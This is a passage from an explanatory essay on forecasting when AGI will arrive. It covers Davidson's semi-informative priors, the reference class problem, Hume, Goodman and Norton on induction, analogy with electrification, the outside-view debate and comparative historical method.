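Davidson keeps Laplace's method but changes its starting assumptions. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, where a prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. It has four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which was 50% for Laplace. Virtual successes are imaginary successes, and their number controls how quickly real failures lower the estimate. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a certain increase in computing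 power.

Suppose there is one virtual success and the first-trial probability is 1/N. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next k attempts produces the same cancelling as before, and the chance of success within those k attempts is:

k / (N − 1 + n + k)

For AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020, n is 64 and k is 16.

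| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

His central choice is 1/300, which is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

The failures change the forecast much less when the first-trial probability is low. They cut a yearly chance of 1/2 by a factor of 33, but they cut one of 1/300 by less than a fifth, because someone who expected to wait centuries isn't surprised to have waited decades. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long. The failures are a good reason to doubt a very high forecast, but they do little to justify a very low one. To get to about 1% with this method, a forecaster has to have believed before the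 research began that AGI would probably take a thousand years or more.

The number of virtual successes matters less. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1/100, fifty years of failure reduce it to 1/150 with 1 virtual success, but to 1/600 with 0.1. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/600 is far too large a reaction to fifty unsurprising years, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

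As with the growth record, the answer depends on whether time is counted in years or in progress. If every year counts equally, the start date can matter a great deal. People have been trying to automate their work for thousands of years, so a forecaster might start counting in 5000 BC, which reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. But technology advanced so slowly in the ancient world that a year then was hardly a full attempt. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, using the growth of French income per head as a rough measure, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 attempts. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then gives a 3.1% chance.

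### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Most of the result now depends on the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure directly. Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
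| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on a stricter view below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He lists 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so his cautious estimate is much lower than the list alone would suggest. It implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research, whereas an estimate of 1/50 implies an even chance in the first fifty years. His lower limit of 1/3000 implies about a 3% chance in a century, and he thinks the chance should be higher when a serious field is working on one of its central aims.

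The method can be checked against other technologies that people were pursuing in 2020. If it gives AGI a high chance, it should give other ambitious projects a similar chance, and it might then predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020. He expects less than half a success per decade from them on average, and he derives the limit of 1/100 from this.

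The limit based on transformative developments assumes that two have already happened, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance should be lower. The comparison with mathematical conjectures uses data from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research.

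The mathematical data are the best of the four, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks someone else's numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more. His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100. The bottom of that range comes mostly from his judgment, because only one class provides a lower limit, and that limit is 1/3000.

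Other reference classes would have given different numbers. Reviewers suggested very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have managed only the last, and it took a very long time. Choosing a class is a problem for any forecast from precedent, but here the choice affects the answer almost directly. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, names its most important parts as the choice of reference classes and the increase that comes from defining a trial differently.

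### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although AI research was a far larger effort in 2020. There were perhaps ten AI researchers in 1956, and by one count 22,400 published work in 2019. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI needs.

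He set the chance per trial so that a typical field of research would get the same forecast as before. American research grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research seems to have grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he assumed the field grew by 11% a year.

At that rate AI gets about 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as roughly 159 failures, and the next 16 years as 40 more attempts. The formula then gives 40/498, or 8%, which matches his result. The extra future attempts raise the forecast by more than the extra failures lower it, because 159 failures are not many for someone who expected to need about 300 attempts.

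He also tried defining trials by compute, the number of calculations a computer performs. Each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system counts as one trial. The price of compute fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected another hundredfold fall by 2036. He also expected companies to spend more. GPT-3's training had cost about $4.6 million, and he considered budgets for 2036 of between $100 million and $100 billion.

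To set the chance per trial, he had to decide how much compute is worth compared with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute. With that ratio, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger one.

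Three other compute versions use estimates from biology, such as the number of calculations a human brain performs by the age of 30. Two of them start counting only at 10^21 operations, about what a brain performs in two weeks, on the assumption that nobody could develop and test AGI with less. GPT-3 used around 300 times that amount, so there had been few failures since that point to lower the forecast. The four compute versions average 15%. Davidson acknowledges that the biological estimates depart from his aim of ignoring how AI works, and they account for part of the increase.

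### From 4% to 8%

For his final estimate, Davidson weighted each version by intuition, then reduced the weight of those under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
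| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also starts most of the counts late, so it counts fewer past failures. He considers the low and high cases quite extreme, since each combines several assumptions that push the estimate in the same direction. In the central estimate, the chance of AGI reaches 10% in about 2044, according to Epoch AI's summary.

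If AGI might be impossible, each year without it makes impossibility more probable, because failure is what one would expect if AGI can't be built. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that rises only to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%, compared with 4.2% if impossibility is ruled out. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9% instead of 18%.

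With Laplace's 1/2, the same calculation gives a 94% weight on impossibility and about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. The forecaster who gave AGI the highest probability in the first year now gives it the lowest probability by 2036. Davidson sees such large swings as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

### What was the first trial?

Nobody could have built AGI within a year of the Dartmouth workshop, but the formula gives AGI a higher probability of arriving in that year than in any later one. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic, and thinks AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. His first-trial probability expresses how long AGI would probably take. He chose it by asking what chance to give the first fifty or hundred years of research, and the figure for the first year follows from the formula.

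He also tested a more realistic version, in which researchers have to solve several independent problems before they can build AGI. This makes early success much less likely. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%, so the probability lost from the early years moved to later ones. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two problems and to 6.9% with a hundred.

This result depends on the forecaster not knowing how many of the problems are still unsolved, since there might be only one left. It therefore doesn't show that the unrealistic first year hardly matters. Suppose instead that three independent problems remain and that each has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, as under Laplace's rule. The chance of solving all three is 0.8%, and with five problems it is 0.03%. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since it implies that solving nine hundred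 problems teaches researchers nothing about the next one. Still, even modest knowledge of how far AI research has progressed could change the answer more than most of the inputs Davidson discusses.

### Precise numbers from vague inputs

Academics reviewed the work before Open Philanthropy published it. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that reporting the final probability to one decimal place, as 7.3%, obscured how vague the inputs were. Davidson himself says that only the first significant figure is meaningful.

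Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. The published version of the report he reviewed lists the inputs for each case in tables and comes with a tool for trying others, which makes the assumptions easier to find but doesn't give readers more reason to accept them.

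The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with using a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both give heads a 50% chance. The number of virtual successes captures some of the difference in what they know, because it determines how far each person's estimate will move after a run of tails. Combining several versions of the model captures some more. But averaging everything into 8% hides the difference, so reporting the range of 1% to 18% is probably more honest. Halpern still regarded the work as an unusually serious attempt at the question.

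The method also may not be able to distinguish one goal from another. A forecaster could use it for a chess program at grandmaster level or for a machine far more capable than any human. Only the inputs would differ, and Davidson concedes that his judgments about them might not change if the goal became slightly easier or harder. He suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but leaves that for future research.

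### Running the formula again in 2026

If AGI is still absent at the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed calendar years, with ten more attempts before the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives:

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 2.6%

This is a new calculation with Davidson's formula, not one of his published results. The denominator is still 379, as it was in 2020, because each passing year moves from the remaining attempts to the failures. Only the numerator changes, so the forecast falls by 1/379 every year. Much of the decline occurs because fewer years remain before the deadline, but the chance for the next single year also falls, from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson's combined estimate declines faster. His central figure for 2036 dropped from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

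The probability from the calendar version can only fall while AGI is absent, because every system that falls short of AGI counts as a failure, however close it comes. This version gives 2.6% after all the progress recorded on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would give the same figure if AI research had achieved nothing since 2020. The probabilities from the researcher and compute versions can rise if forecasters expect those inputs to grow faster, but these versions also don't account for what the resulting systems can do.

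Davidson left this evidence out deliberately. He wanted to know what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 he thought that leaving the evidence out made his forecasts for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

Davidson expected some of the evidence to support a higher probability over the following decades. Surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his, as did his colleague Ajeya Cotra's study of how much compute transformative AI might need. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's study implied a median date about thirty years away, and that Davidson's was significantly later.

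He suggests starting with the result and then asking whether other evidence supports a higher or lower probability. For a forecaster in 2026, that evidence includes everything AI systems have learned to do in seventy years, which is a lot to leave out of the starting estimate.

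## Which past cases does AI belong with?

Davidson's result depends heavily on which past projects he compares AGI with, and other forecasts from precedent have the same weakness. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It is also software, and armed forces want it as a weapon. Building a machine equal to the human mind is an old, unfulfilled ambition, like immortality. Some people think the closest comparison is the arrival of a new intelligent species. All of these descriptions could fit the same machine, but the past cases in each class had very different outcomes.

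| Class | Past cases | What they suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | A major effect on productivity after roughly 20 to 80 years |
| Decisive weapons | The atomic bomb | A sudden jump in power, with rivals catching up in 4 to 19 years |
| Software | Web browsers, smartphone apps | Millions of users within a few years, because a copy costs almost nothing |
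| Ancient grand ambitions | Immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead, flight to the Moon | One success in four, after thousands of years |
| New intelligent species | *Homo sapiens* | The newcomer takes over |

Some of these rows are compatible, because the bomb is a precedent for how AI arrives and electricity is a precedent for how its effects spread. But AI is both software and a general-purpose technology, and those two rows give conflicting forecasts of how fast it will spread. Even one row can support opposite forecasts, depending on which cases it includes. *Homo sapiens* took over the planet, but most of the new human species went extinct if the class also includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*.

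Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the base rates alone can't show which class to use. In the 1860s the logician John Venn illustrated the problem with invented figures. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis are better off for it. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but he should avoid Madeira according to the first and go there according to the second.

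A doctor could settle Smith's case by finding out how other Englishmen with tuberculosis had fared in Madeira. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this a general rule to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The rule doesn't help much with AI, because AI is the only member of the narrower class, which would be something like software that is also a general-purpose technology and can do intellectual work by itself.

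### Why a different definition of probability doesn't help

Defining probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class leads to this problem, but Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the other definitions have versions of it.

The classical definition of probability counts equally possible outcomes, so the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Laplace's rule had this problem when applied to AGI, since dividing a decade into months instead of years made early success look more likely. Logical theories define probability as how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, which varies with the language used to describe the evidence. Propensity theories treat probability as a physical tendency, like a coin's tendency to land heads. But a coin has that tendency only in a certain kind of toss, and someone has to decide which tosses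 count as the same kind.

Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent. One person can then be 90% confident that AI will spread slowly and another 10% confident, without either making a mistake. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory theories" because they don't explain why anyone should let such a number guide their decisions. If a subjectivist adds a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, the believer again has to choose a class.

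Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional on some description. Smith's chance of benefiting given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. AI could likewise have one chance of spreading slowly given that it is a general-purpose technology and another given that it is software. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem of which probability to act on. Doctors have the same problem with individual patients. In *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) argues that treating a patient's risk as a degree of belief doesn't solve it, because the doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief.

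### What makes a past pattern a guide to the future?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from past cases. Someone who argues that AI will be slow because steam and electricity were slow assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because a world that suddenly changes involves no contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, since the argument that it has always held and so will continue to hold relies on the same assumption. Hume's argument applies equally to every forecast, so it doesn't favour fast or slow AI, but it does show that "it has always happened this way" is an incomplete reason.

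In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that the future can't resemble the past in every respect, so a forecaster has to choose which similarities to expect. His example was an invented colour, "grue". With 2030 as the cut-off date, something is grue if it is green and was examined before 2030, or if it is blue and wasn't. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2030 will be green if emeralds stay green, but blue if they stay grue. The evidence fits both predictions equally well, yet everybody expects green.

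Goodman thought people can safely project "green" because they have used the word in many successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue" in any. The categories in AI forecasting have much less of a record. Steam, electricity and computers were all general-purpose technologies that took decades to raise productivity. None of them could plan its own use, so people had to work out how to reorganise around them. "General-purpose technologies are slow" and "technologies that can't plan their own use are slow" fit those three cases equally well, but they could give different forecasts for AI. The second generalisation is less artificial than "grue", and economists have used the term "general-purpose technology" only since the 1990s, mostly to explain the past.

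The same choice comes up whenever forecasters extend a curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32, while an S-shaped curve that starts in almost the same way but levels off at 1,000 reaches 31. With real data the two would be very hard to tell apart at that point, but after ten years the first is at 1,024 and the second is at 506. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the history of technology, and Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data but thinks S-curves fit it better.

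Forecasters have made mistakes both by assuming that growth would level off and by assuming that it would keep accelerating. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, though he meant this only as a rough indication. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. A century earlier the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling of coal output to technology and even to thought, and predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreements about transformative AI are mostly about how technology changes over history, rather than about the technology itself. This seems right about the choice of curve, but how well AI systems work is still a technical question, and it affects which precedents fit.

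John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks nobody has found a universal rule for induction because there isn't one. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but someone who melts a few candles can't draw the same kind of conclusion about all wax. The two arguments have the same form, but the first relies on the fact that samples of one element generally share such properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton's slogan, "All induction is local", means that facts about the subject, rather than the form of the argument, justify an inference.

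If he is right, the record of slow technologies supports a forecast about AI only if something about general-purpose technologies makes them slow. They may have no such common cause. Steam was slow mostly because the engine had to improve, and electricity mostly because factories had to change.

*For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) objects that Norton's local inferences still rely on general principles, such as the one about elements, and that justifying those principles brings back Hume's problem. It recommends proposing general hypotheses and testing their consequences instead. The objection is serious for a theory of induction but changes little for a forecaster. On either view, a forecaster who argues from electrification has to say what made it slow and find evidence that this was the cause.

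### Testing the comparison with electricity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share another similarity. Such an argument can rest on a single past case, so it must be judged by something other than the number of cases.

In the 1960s, Mary Hesse proposed conditions for a fruitful scientific analogy. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she required that the corresponding parts be similar, that causal relations connect the parts on each side, and that the two sides have no known difference in the causes that matter. Her example was sound and light. Echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour, and in both cases waves explain how these features are connected. Even a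 good analogy can mislead. Because sound needs a medium such as air, physicists inferred that light must need one too, and they spent decades looking for a medium that doesn't exist.

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) argues that a good analogical argument has to state a clear relationship that could hold more generally. His test requires a known link, in the past case, between the features the two cases share and the outcome being predicted. It also requires reason to think the link could hold in the new case, which means that nothing essential to it is known to be missing there. Differences that play no part in the link don't matter. For example, AI's lack of copper windings doesn't weaken an analogy with the slow spread of electrification, because the windings didn't cause the slowness.

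The claim "electrification was slow, so AI will be" is too vague to test. "Slow" has to mean the forty years or so that passed before factory productivity surged, so the claim is about diffusion.

There is fairly good American evidence that motors gave their largest benefit only after a costly reorganisation, which owners put off. The table compares the main causes of that delay to what firms face with AI.

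| Cause of the delay in electrification | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| Owners had to redesign factories to get the main benefit | Partly: firms may have to reorganise work, but they seldom need new buildings |
| The old plant still worked, and owners had already paid for it | Probably: existing software, contracts and staff skills also keep working |
| Toolmakers had designed machines to run from belts | Probably: most procedures and much software assume a human user |
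| Utilities had to build power stations and networks | Much less for users, who already have computers and internet connections, though AI companies need more data centres |

A narrower version of the claim passes Bartha's test: if firms have to reorganise to get the main benefit of AI, that benefit will probably come well after they first use it. The claim that the delay will be about forty years fails, because part of electricity's forty-year delay came from building a supply network, which most users of AI already have. AI may also be delayed for the same reason as steam, if present systems aren't yet good enough for much of the work. That could make the lag longer or shorter than electricity's, depending on how fast the systems improve.

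The narrower claim would also fail if AI systems did much of the reorganising themselves, because electric motors could not redesign factories. The history of electrification shows why this possibility matters, but we can't tell from it whether AI systems will do this.

Even a claim that passes Bartha's test is only plausible. The test doesn't produce a probability, and it leaves some judgment to the person applying it. Norton complains that Hesse's and Bartha's accounts both keep adding detail to a general form but always leave something to intuition. Bartha (2020) agrees with him that analogical reasoning has no universal formal rule. The test is still useful because it turns a vague dispute about whether AI is "like" electricity into several factual questions about firms.

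Comparing AI to a new intelligent species is a weaker basis for forecasting. Researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals died out, so no link between superior intelligence and their extinction has been established. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes analogies that support predictions from analogies that supply concepts. The species comparison may supply concepts that help people think about machines with goals of their own, but it doesn't provide a base rate.

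### The dispute over the "outside view"

AI forecasters have had much the same argument, mostly separately from the philosophers. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, begins with a remark that no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capabilities), so trying to understand one requires the outside view. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if people had seen many takeoffs.

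He complains that the term "outside view" has come to cover practices with little in common. Besides counting similar cases, people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He found that people described Cotra's model of AI timelines both as an outside view and as an inside view. His rough impression is that only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class, but he was working from memories of conversations and didn't measure the fraction.

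His more serious charge is that the other practices get undeserved credibility from research on reference classes. Psychologists such as Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that starting from base rates helps people forecast. Someone who adds ten years to a forecast because AI enthusiasts tend to be too optimistic may also call this the outside view, but the ten years came from intuition. Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the actual method instead.

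Ben Garfinkel replied that he had rarely met this confusion. In his experience, people usually make clear whether they are extending a trend or deferring to experts. He would prefer them to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because there are always several. He also thinks most of the practices are alike in relying on statistical patterns rather than on a causal model of the thing being forecast. Even distrust of strange claims can fit this description. Someone who knows nothing about cancer can reject a flyer about a secret cure for it because nearly all such flyers are wrong.

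Garfinkel argues that Tetlock's studies still support using base rates, even for questions unlike those in the tournaments. The studies suggest that people who forecast complex events from their own causal models often do very badly, so a base rate doesn't have to be very good to be an improvement. Tournament forecasters also have to choose among many possible reference classes for every question, and they seem to manage. He admits that the evidence gets weaker as questions become less like those in the tournaments.

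Garfinkel's best example concerns a claim, common among AI forecasters a few years earlier, that AI had just reached the intelligence of an insect. They argued that computers had recently matched an insect's brain in computing power, so human-level intelligence should arrive when computers matched a human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that clever people had made similar claims before. Hans Moravec thought around 1990 that insect-level intelligence had recently arrived, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom dated it to the 1970s. A forecaster who knew this would trust the new claim less, even without finding the mistake in it. These past claims are a useful reference class because they are judgments of the same kind about the same subject. But they are evidence about how reliable such judgments are, and much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will come.

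Garfinkel's defence supports looking for base rates more than it supports any particular base rate for AGI. Tournament questions, such as whether a country will have a coup within five years, usually have many past cases and are resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn which reference classes work. A forecaster who picks a bad reference class for AGI may not find out for decades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that changing the word would help, because people would just call the same habit "reference class forecasting". He proposed that if the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy and shouldn't have the authority of a base rate. He said the experiments that support base rates involve drawing again "from the same bag", such as predicting how late someone will buy this year's Christmas presents from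 how late they were in earlier years. Another commenter objected that even this takes judgment, since the person has to decide whether to count the last ten years or only those since they grew up. That is true, but this judgment is far easier than deciding whether AI belongs in the same class as the steam engine.

Yudkowsky calls it "reference class tennis" when two sides argue by citing rival reference classes. He had used the phrase in an earlier argument with Karnofsky about whether advanced AI would be a tool that gives advice and leaves decisions to people, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI would differ from Google Maps much more than Google Maps differs from similar software. Each side can always name a class of machines that supports its view on whether AI will stay a tool, but neither learns anything about AI by doing so. He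 preferred to describe a specific design and work out what it would do.

A critic replied that ignoring past patterns and reasoning from details was just a way to win the argument over reference classes while pretending to stay out of it. That approach also assumes that AI is the sort of subject where such reasoning works. The critic has a point, and the record of confident, detailed forecasts is a good reason for caution. But Yudkowsky is still right that naming another reference class doesn't show that the first one was wrong. Only evidence about which similarities matter can show that.

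His rule needs such evidence too, because whether AI differs from electricity more than steam did depends on which differences count. If the ability to plan matters most, AI differs from both more than they differ from each other. That is not obvious if what matters most is how much firms have to reorganise.

Reviewers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed about his advice to avoid the term "outside view". One thought that the term could still be useful despite being misused, and that telling people to avoid it had made conversations worse. Another agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an "outside view" had overstated the strength of his argument, but still used "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. That distinction is useful as long as nobody treats the label as evidence.

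### Using several classes at once

A forecaster who can't choose a class might take a weighted average of the forecasts from all of them, as Davidson did with his different ways of counting attempts. As an invented example, suppose general-purpose technologies imply a 5% chance that AI will sharply raise productivity growth within ten years, and software implies a 60% chance. With equal weights, the forecast is 32.5%.

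Averaging protects against the worst mistakes. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Average score of the two separate forecasts | Score of the 32.5% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises sharply | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| It does not | 0.18 | 0.11 |

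The averaged forecast scores better in both cases, as it would for any two different probabilities. Someone with no idea which class to trust is therefore better off averaging than picking one at random. Writing down the weights also makes the disagreement easier to see, because two people may find they accept the same base rates and differ only in how much they trust each class.

But the averaged forecast isn't necessarily accurate, since if somebody knows which of the two classes is better, averaging can't improve on using that class alone. The forecast also depends heavily on the weights. It is 16% with 80% of the weight on general-purpose technologies, and 49% with 80% on software.

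An equally weighted forecast depends on how the forecaster counts the classes, so equal weights are not neutral. If software is one class with a 60% chance, and steam, electricity and computers together are another with a 5% chance, the forecast is 32.5%. Counting steam, electricity and computers as three classes with a 5% chance each lowers it to about 19% without any new evidence. The classical definition of probability has the same problem with dividing up possibilities.

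An insurer with records of thousands of houses can check whether a building's age or the state of its wiring predicts fires better, and weight the two accordingly. There is no such record for AGI, so a forecaster has to weight each class of past cases by asking why it turned out as it did and whether the same cause is at work in AI. Someone who puts 80% on general-purpose technologies presumably thinks that reorganising firms will be the main obstacle. That is a causal claim about AI, which people hoped to avoid making by using base rates.

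Kokotajlo criticises a common version of this compromise, in which people combine outside-view and inside-view methods and choose the weights by intuition. He says neither Tetlock's advice nor the tournaments support it. Intuitive weights may sometimes work well, but the research on base rates doesn't show that they do.

Averaging across classes can also produce a forecast that none of them supports. If one class suggests that the main effects will take five years and another suggests forty, the average is about 22 years. A firm or a government would probably do better to keep the two possibilities separate and decide in advance which evidence would favour one over the other. For example, large productivity gains at firms that had changed little except their software would be a reason to give less weight to electrification.

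## Can close comparison of a few cases stand in for repeated observation?

A forecaster who weights past cases by their causes has to know what those causes were, and there are too few technology transitions to identify them statistically. Scholars of revolutions and states have the same problem, and many of them use comparative historical analysis, which systematically compares a small number of cases, with attention to sequence and mechanism, to identify causes. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, for example, compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions.

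Close comparison of a few cases is common in political science. Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, sampled 107 articles from three journals and found that just under half had all three features they consider central to the approach. These articles start from an outcome and look for its causes, treat causes as necessary or sufficient for it, and test explanations against the detailed events inside each case.

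### Mill's methods and the small-number problem

Much of this reasoning goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate two of his methods with students who fall ill after lunch. Four sick students ate different meals, but every meal included coleslaw. By the method of agreement, coleslaw is the likely cause because it is the only thing the sick students had in common. The method of difference compares students whose lunches were the same except for the coleslaw. If only the one who ate it falls ill, coleslaw is again the likely cause.

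Steam, electricity and computers were all slow to raise productivity, and looking for a shared feature that explains this is an example of the method of agreement. Comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power is closer to the method of difference, since both use the same chain reaction and the American government paid for the early work on both. But bombs and power stations also have different buyers, costs and competitors, so many possible explanations for their different outcomes remain.

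Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, quotes Mill as saying that using the method of difference in politics was "completely out of the question", because no two countries are alike in every respect but one. Lijphart thinks this standard is too strict, though he accepts that comparison is a very imperfect substitute for an experiment.

He attributes the difficulty to having many variables and few cases. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether education makes people more likely to take part in politics. Younger people have had more schooling, so the researcher divides the sample into age groups and looks for the relationship within each one. This works well with thousands of people, but dividing five technologies by even two conditions can leave groups of one or none.

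Lijphart suggests four remedies. A researcher can add cases from other countries or earlier periods, merge variables that measure nearly the same thing, concentrate on a few key variables, or choose cases that are already alike in most respects. He repeats the sociologist Neil Smelser's advice that a study of industrialisation should compare northern with southern Italy before comparing Italy with Germany, because the two countries also differ in culture and government. Choosing similar cases usually leaves fewer of them, which works against the first remedy of adding cases. Lijphart also recommends treating a close comparison as the first stage of research and then testing its conclusions on as large a sample as possible, which nobody can do yet for technologies that match human thinking.

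### Five technologies and five conditions

A small example shows how serious the problem is. A forecaster who wants to know what makes a technology spread quickly might call a transition fast if half the likely users had the technology within 25 years of its first practical version. For electric motors, the likely users are American factories; for nuclear weapons, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council; for reactors, the American electricity supply; and for personal computers and the internet, the American public.

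Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of factory power, and reactors never supplied half of American electricity. Three of the five governments had nuclear weapons within seven years. By 2000, about half of American households had a computer, 23 years after the first mass-market models. About half of American adults were online by then, less than ten years after the World Wide Web opened to the public.

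| Technology | State paid for most early development | Users had to rebuild workplaces | Suppliers needed costly new plants | An older product did much the same job | Regulated utilities sold it | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Fast |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow |
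| Personal computers | No | No | No | No | No | Fast |
| The internet | Yes | No | No | No | No | Fast |
| AI | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |

Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations. The five past cases fill five of them, and AI belongs to one of the 27 empty ones. A complete rule would assign either a fast or a slow transition to each of the 32 combinations. Since the past cases don't settle the outcome for any of the empty ones, 2^27 rules, or about 134 million, fit all five cases.

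Most of those rules would be very complicated, but two simple explanations, each with a single condition, fit every case. One is that a transition is slow if an older product does much the same job, as steam engines did for factories and coal did for power stations. The other is that a transition is slow if regulated utilities sell the technology. Both are plausible and equally simple, and these five cases can't show which is right, because in each case either both conditions hold or neither does.

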